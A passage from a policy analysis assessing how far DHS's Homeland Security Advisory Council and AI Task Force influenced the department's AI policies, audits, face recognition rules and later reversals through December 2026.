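Advice is more likely to have influenced a measure if it came before the measure, matches it in content and is credited in an official document, and if no law or presidential order already required the measure.

None of them is conclusive. Officials could have seen the Council's drafts before the vote, so even the order of events leaves room for doubt. A match in content means little if the advice was commonplace, as "test AI for bias" was by 2023. Departments also sometimes use ideas without crediting them. A prior legal requirement is strong evidence that the measure would have existed without the advice, although advisers could still have changed its details.

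### Measures taken by the day of the Council's vote

Mayorkas signed Policy Statement 139-06 in August 2023. It allowed DHS to acquire and use AI only in ways consistent with the Constitution, other laws and the 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI. It also barred AI systems that support decisions based on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, gender, age, disability and several other characteristics, according to DHS. The word "inappropriate" left officials to judge when they could consider such characteristics.

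Hysen (2023) told the House in *Testimony of Eric Hysen* that the defence authorization act for fiscal 2023 had required the policy that DHS credited to the Task Force. Congress passed that act in December 2022, before Mayorkas gave the Task Force or the Council its AI work, so DHS would have needed such a policy without them. The Task Force contributed the wording, some of which the 2020 order had already settled. The Council did not vote on its public report until 14 September.

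The face recognition rules, Directive 026-11, are better evidence of the Task Force's influence. The directive is dated 11 September 2023, three days before the Council's vote, and DHS again credited the Task Force. Hysen gave the legal basis for 139-06 but mentioned none for these rules, which he described as a follow-up.

The directive required DHS to review every existing use of face recognition and to test all systems periodically. The privacy office, the civil rights office and Hysen's own office had to review new uses. Besides giving US citizens an opt-out and forbidding action on a face match alone, the directive banned using the technology for "wide-scale monitoring" or to target people for exercising their constitutional rights, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Removes from Website Directive on Face Recognition and Face Capture Technologies*.

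Mayorkas named Hysen Chief AI Officer on 14 September, the day the Council approved its proposal for a central AI office that could enforce policy. The two ideas are related, but DHS had created a post rather than an office. In its announcement, DHS said Hysen would promote AI innovation and safety and advise the Secretary, but did not mention any power to enforce policy. He kept his job as chief information officer. DHS also described the Council's two AI subcommittees in the announcement, without connecting them to the appointment.

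Mayorkas had simpler reasons than the Council's report to choose Hysen as Chief AI Officer, since Hysen already co-chaired the Task Force. Mayorkas may also have read a draft of the report. Six weeks after the appointment, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which led to a requirement for every major agency to have a Chief AI Officer. DHS was probably only months early.

### Measures after Executive Order 14110

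The remaining measures pass the first test because they came after the Council's vote. But they also came after the executive order of 30 October 2023, so it is difficult to credit the Council with them. The order directed DHS to promote AI safety standards abroad, protect networks and critical infrastructure, reduce the risk that someone uses AI to build weapons of mass destruction, combat theft of AI-related intellectual property and help attract skilled workers.

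In March 2024, DHS published its AI roadmap, which aimed to use AI responsibly in the department's missions, promote AI safety nationwide and lead through partnerships. The roadmap's commitments to AI that is "rigorously tested" and "transparent and explainable" appear in almost the same words in Hysen's testimony six months earlier. Nothing in the Council's known recommendations matches them as closely, which suggests that the language came from the department's own staff.

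It is also reasonable to credit the Task Force with starting the department's generative AI pilots, since Hysen had placed the plan for such trials under it in September 2023. A year after the executive order, DHS announced that it had tested three pilots and described the tests as successful, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. DHS also introduced DHSChat, an internal chatbot, and in January 2025 it published a playbook of lessons from the pilots for other public bodies, according to GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* (2025).

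The White House had more influence on the AI Corps, a drive to hire 50 specialists. Mayorkas and Hysen launched it in February 2024 and announced the first ten hires in June. DHS said the recruits would work on fentanyl, online child abuse and critical infrastructure, which were all on the Task Force's 2023 list, and on immigration services and cybersecurity. But it connected the hiring to the "National AI Talent Surge" in Biden's order, and the first director, Michael Boyce, had helped write the order's section on the government's use of generative AI. In its announcement, DHS mentioned the Task Force as background and did not mention the Council.

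The AI Safety and Security Board is the easiest case to trace, because DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) cites the subsection of Biden's order that called for it. The board could have up to 35 members from business, universities, government and elsewhere, with the Secretary as a non-voting chair. Like the Council, it could only advise, and its subject was the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. But it was exempt from the federal law on advisory committees that applied to the Council, so Mayorkas would not have needed a special legal ground each time he wanted to close a meeting.

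The closest match to the Council's main recommendation is the AI office that the White House proposed in its 2025 budget request, six months after the Council's vote. The timing and content are consistent with the Council's influence, but no known document credits the Council, and by then Biden's order alone had given DHS enough new AI work to justify an office.

### The audits and what DHS changed

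According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), DHS had a process for reviewing entries in its AI inventory but did not confirm that they were really AI. For the tool that detects personal information in cyber threat reports, officials had not documented where the development data came from or assessed whether it was reliable. GAO made eight recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them.

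GAO has since closed all eight recommendations as implemented. DHS made a manager in each component responsible for the accuracy of that component's entries. CISA documented the tool's data sources, began measuring its rate of false detections and wrote procedures for testing it. An outside audit prompted these fixes, rather than the Task Force's policies, and most of them concern a single low-profile tool.

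The inventory grew from 41 uses in September 2023 to 158 active ones in December 2024, though some of that growth probably reflects better reporting. By 2025 law enforcement was the most common use, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). GAO reviewed the January 2026 edition and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This finding seems to conflict with Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's criticism of the department's disclosures, partly because a complete entry can still contain little information about how well a tool works. The entries for immigration enforcement include few such details.

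Exemptions are a more serious problem. White House rules presume that AI used for law enforcement or biometrics is "high-impact", which means agencies must manage its risks more strictly. An agency can decide that the presumption is wrong for a particular use, and FedScoop reported that DHS appeared to do this often in its January 2026 inventory. DHS updated the inventory again in July, more than three months after the deadline. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, credited DHS for revising it at all, according to FedScoop.

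GAO's other review examined the assessments of AI risks to infrastructure that Biden's order required from the agencies responsible for sectors such as water, energy and transport. The assessments were due to DHS by 29 January 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that December under the same main title as the inventory review, covered all 17 of them. Every assessment listed uses of AI, and 16 described ways to reduce risks. But only one estimated how likely any of the risks were, and none measured the overall level of risk, which combines the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do.

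Priorities are hard to set without that measure. An AI fault that could black out a region once in a century calls for a different amount of money and attention than one that delays a few trains every week. Ten of the assessments did not connect their proposed safeguards to particular risks, and the other seven did so only in part.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, a lack of data and how quickly AI was changing. DHS was also partly to blame because it had not asked for likelihoods or risk levels in its initial guidance. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO still found gaps in it. DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025.

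CISA's guidance for the assessments improved on the way Mayorkas had divided the Council's work. It covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in an AI system's design or use. The second category includes the corrupted cargo-screening model that neither Council subcommittee was clearly assigned to study. This category might have come from the Council's restricted threats report, but nobody can check that without the text.

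### The civil liberties criticisms

In May 2024, Jake Laperruque gave a House committee CDT's view of the roadmap (*Testimony of Jake Laperruque*, 2024). He called it a positive step but wanted its principles turned into concrete rules. He argued that independent experts should test each system before the government buys it, and test it again in real conditions with the settings staff would use. He also said that trained people should check the results and that agencies should ban some uses, such as scoring individuals on whether they will commit crimes.

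DHS adopted some of this in January 2025, when Directive 139-08 replaced Policy Statement 139-06. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, the directive barred staff from relying on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement action or for denying government benefits. It also barred them from using AI for improper profiling or for "unlawful or improper" large-scale surveillance, and from basing decisions on improper predictions of a person's behaviour. The directive set requirements for buying, testing and operating AI and for reporting incidents.

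CDT's advice came before the new rules and partly matches them, but this does not prove that Laperruque's testimony changed them. The bans were also weaker than he had wanted, because a ban on "improper" predictions could still allow predictions that an official considers proper.

Just Futures Law, a group of immigrant rights lawyers, criticized particular systems in more detail. In *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*, its executive director, Shah (2025), wrote that DHS had often certified its own compliance instead of using an outside reviewer, and had asked for extensions for surveillance tools that it classed as affecting people's rights. Shah also objected to the "Hurricane Score", which ICE uses in deciding whether to release people from detention and how closely to monitor them. According to the inventory, DHS does not tell those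 people or their lawyers the score.

According to Shah, DHS also left fields in the inventory blank and gave contract numbers that matched no purchase. It labeled some systems "retired" when it had only decided that they were not AI, so readers could not tell whether a tool was still in use.

Shah also said that DHS officials met the group, answered its questions and published pages naming tools they had not previously identified. By the end of 2024 DHS had shut down several programmes, including one that analysed the text of asylum applications for signs of fraud. Shah credits pressure from civil rights groups. If that is right, the closures are a substantial concession. But this is the critics' explanation, and an approaching White House deadline for risky AI systems could also have played a part.

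### Face recognition without the 2023 rules

Directive 026-11 was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 but disappeared soon afterwards, and the department now marks the page as archived. Removing a directive from a website does not repeal it, but there is other evidence that the rules no longer apply. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, WIRED reviewed records showing that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantled its centralised privacy reviews.

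After those changes, DHS approved Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition phone app. ICE and CBP began using it in May 2025, and by February 2026 ICE had used it 100,000 times in the field. WIRED reported that the app could not reliably verify who people were. *You Can't Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports, based on an internal DHS document obtained by 404 Media, that people cannot decline a scan and that the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

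The old opt-out would not have helped these people, because it never covered law enforcement. The requirements for testing and for review by the privacy and civil rights offices mattered more, because those reviews could have exposed the app's limits before agents used it on the street. The Task Force's clearest achievement in 2023 lasted less than two years and was not in force when ICE adopted the kind of system it was meant to control.

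The civil rights office had also led the Task Force's Responsible Use Group, which assessed risks in the Task Force's projects. Shah wrote in April 2025 that the new administration had "gutted" the office. She noted that the office had no power to enforce its advice even before that.

### What survives in December 2026

The September 2026 revision of Directive 139-08, the department's general AI policy, keeps most of the January 2025 text, including the ban on improper mass surveillance, Wilkinson reported. It drops or edits passages about equity and underserved communities. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now only has to ensure that it complies with existing ones.

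The revision also directs DHS to share its AI code, models and data across the department and the rest of government, and to publish code as open-source software. Bowman thought publishing code could make the department more transparent. He also warned that a component might take a model that had passed a privacy review for one mission and use it for a very different one.

The Chief AI Officer post also remains, now with the power to grant waivers. Bowman objected that the officer needs no independent review, does not have to notify Congress or the public, and can leave a waiver in place indefinitely. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expected any competent officer to find a justification. The only official response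 that Wilkinson reported was ICE's statement about its surveillance contract, which did not address this criticism.

It is less clear who holds the post of Chief AI Officer. Hysen was both chief information officer and Chief AI Officer, but the jobs are separate. In August 2026 DHS chose Kyle Schutt to replace Antoine McCord as chief information officer, according to *DHS picks new CIO with deep DOGE roots* (Wilkinson, 2026). Schutt had belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, since it began. *Kyle Schutt to Serve as Acting DHS Chief Information Officer* (Jamison, 2026) described the appointment as temporary. Neither report establishes that Schutt also took charge of AI.

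The Task Force lasted beyond its first year, since the inspector general was still criticizing its unfinished work in early 2025. Neither co-chair still holds the job he had when he led it. Kusnezov has left the department, and Hysen's old job has changed hands twice. There is no clear evidence that the Task Force is still active.

The Safety and Security Board's status is also uncertain. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but that alone did not abolish the board, because Mayorkas had also relied on the Homeland Security Act to create it. The Act lets a Secretary create advisory bodies. But the Secretary had to renew the board every two years, so it would have needed renewal by about April 2026.

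In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including the Homeland Security Advisory Council. Later that year it appointed a new Council with Henry McMaster, the governor of South Carolina, as chair. The new members have no obligation to pursue their predecessors' AI recommendations.

Budget plans for fiscal 2026 suggest that the practical work now sits more with CBP than with the Science and Technology Directorate. CBP's budget included $137 million for a national scanning platform that will supply data to AI models at ports of entry, according to GovWin. The directorate's included $180,000 for an AI expert to help improve governance across the department. The two sums are hard to compare because scanners cost far more than staff, but CBP will decide how to use the platform.
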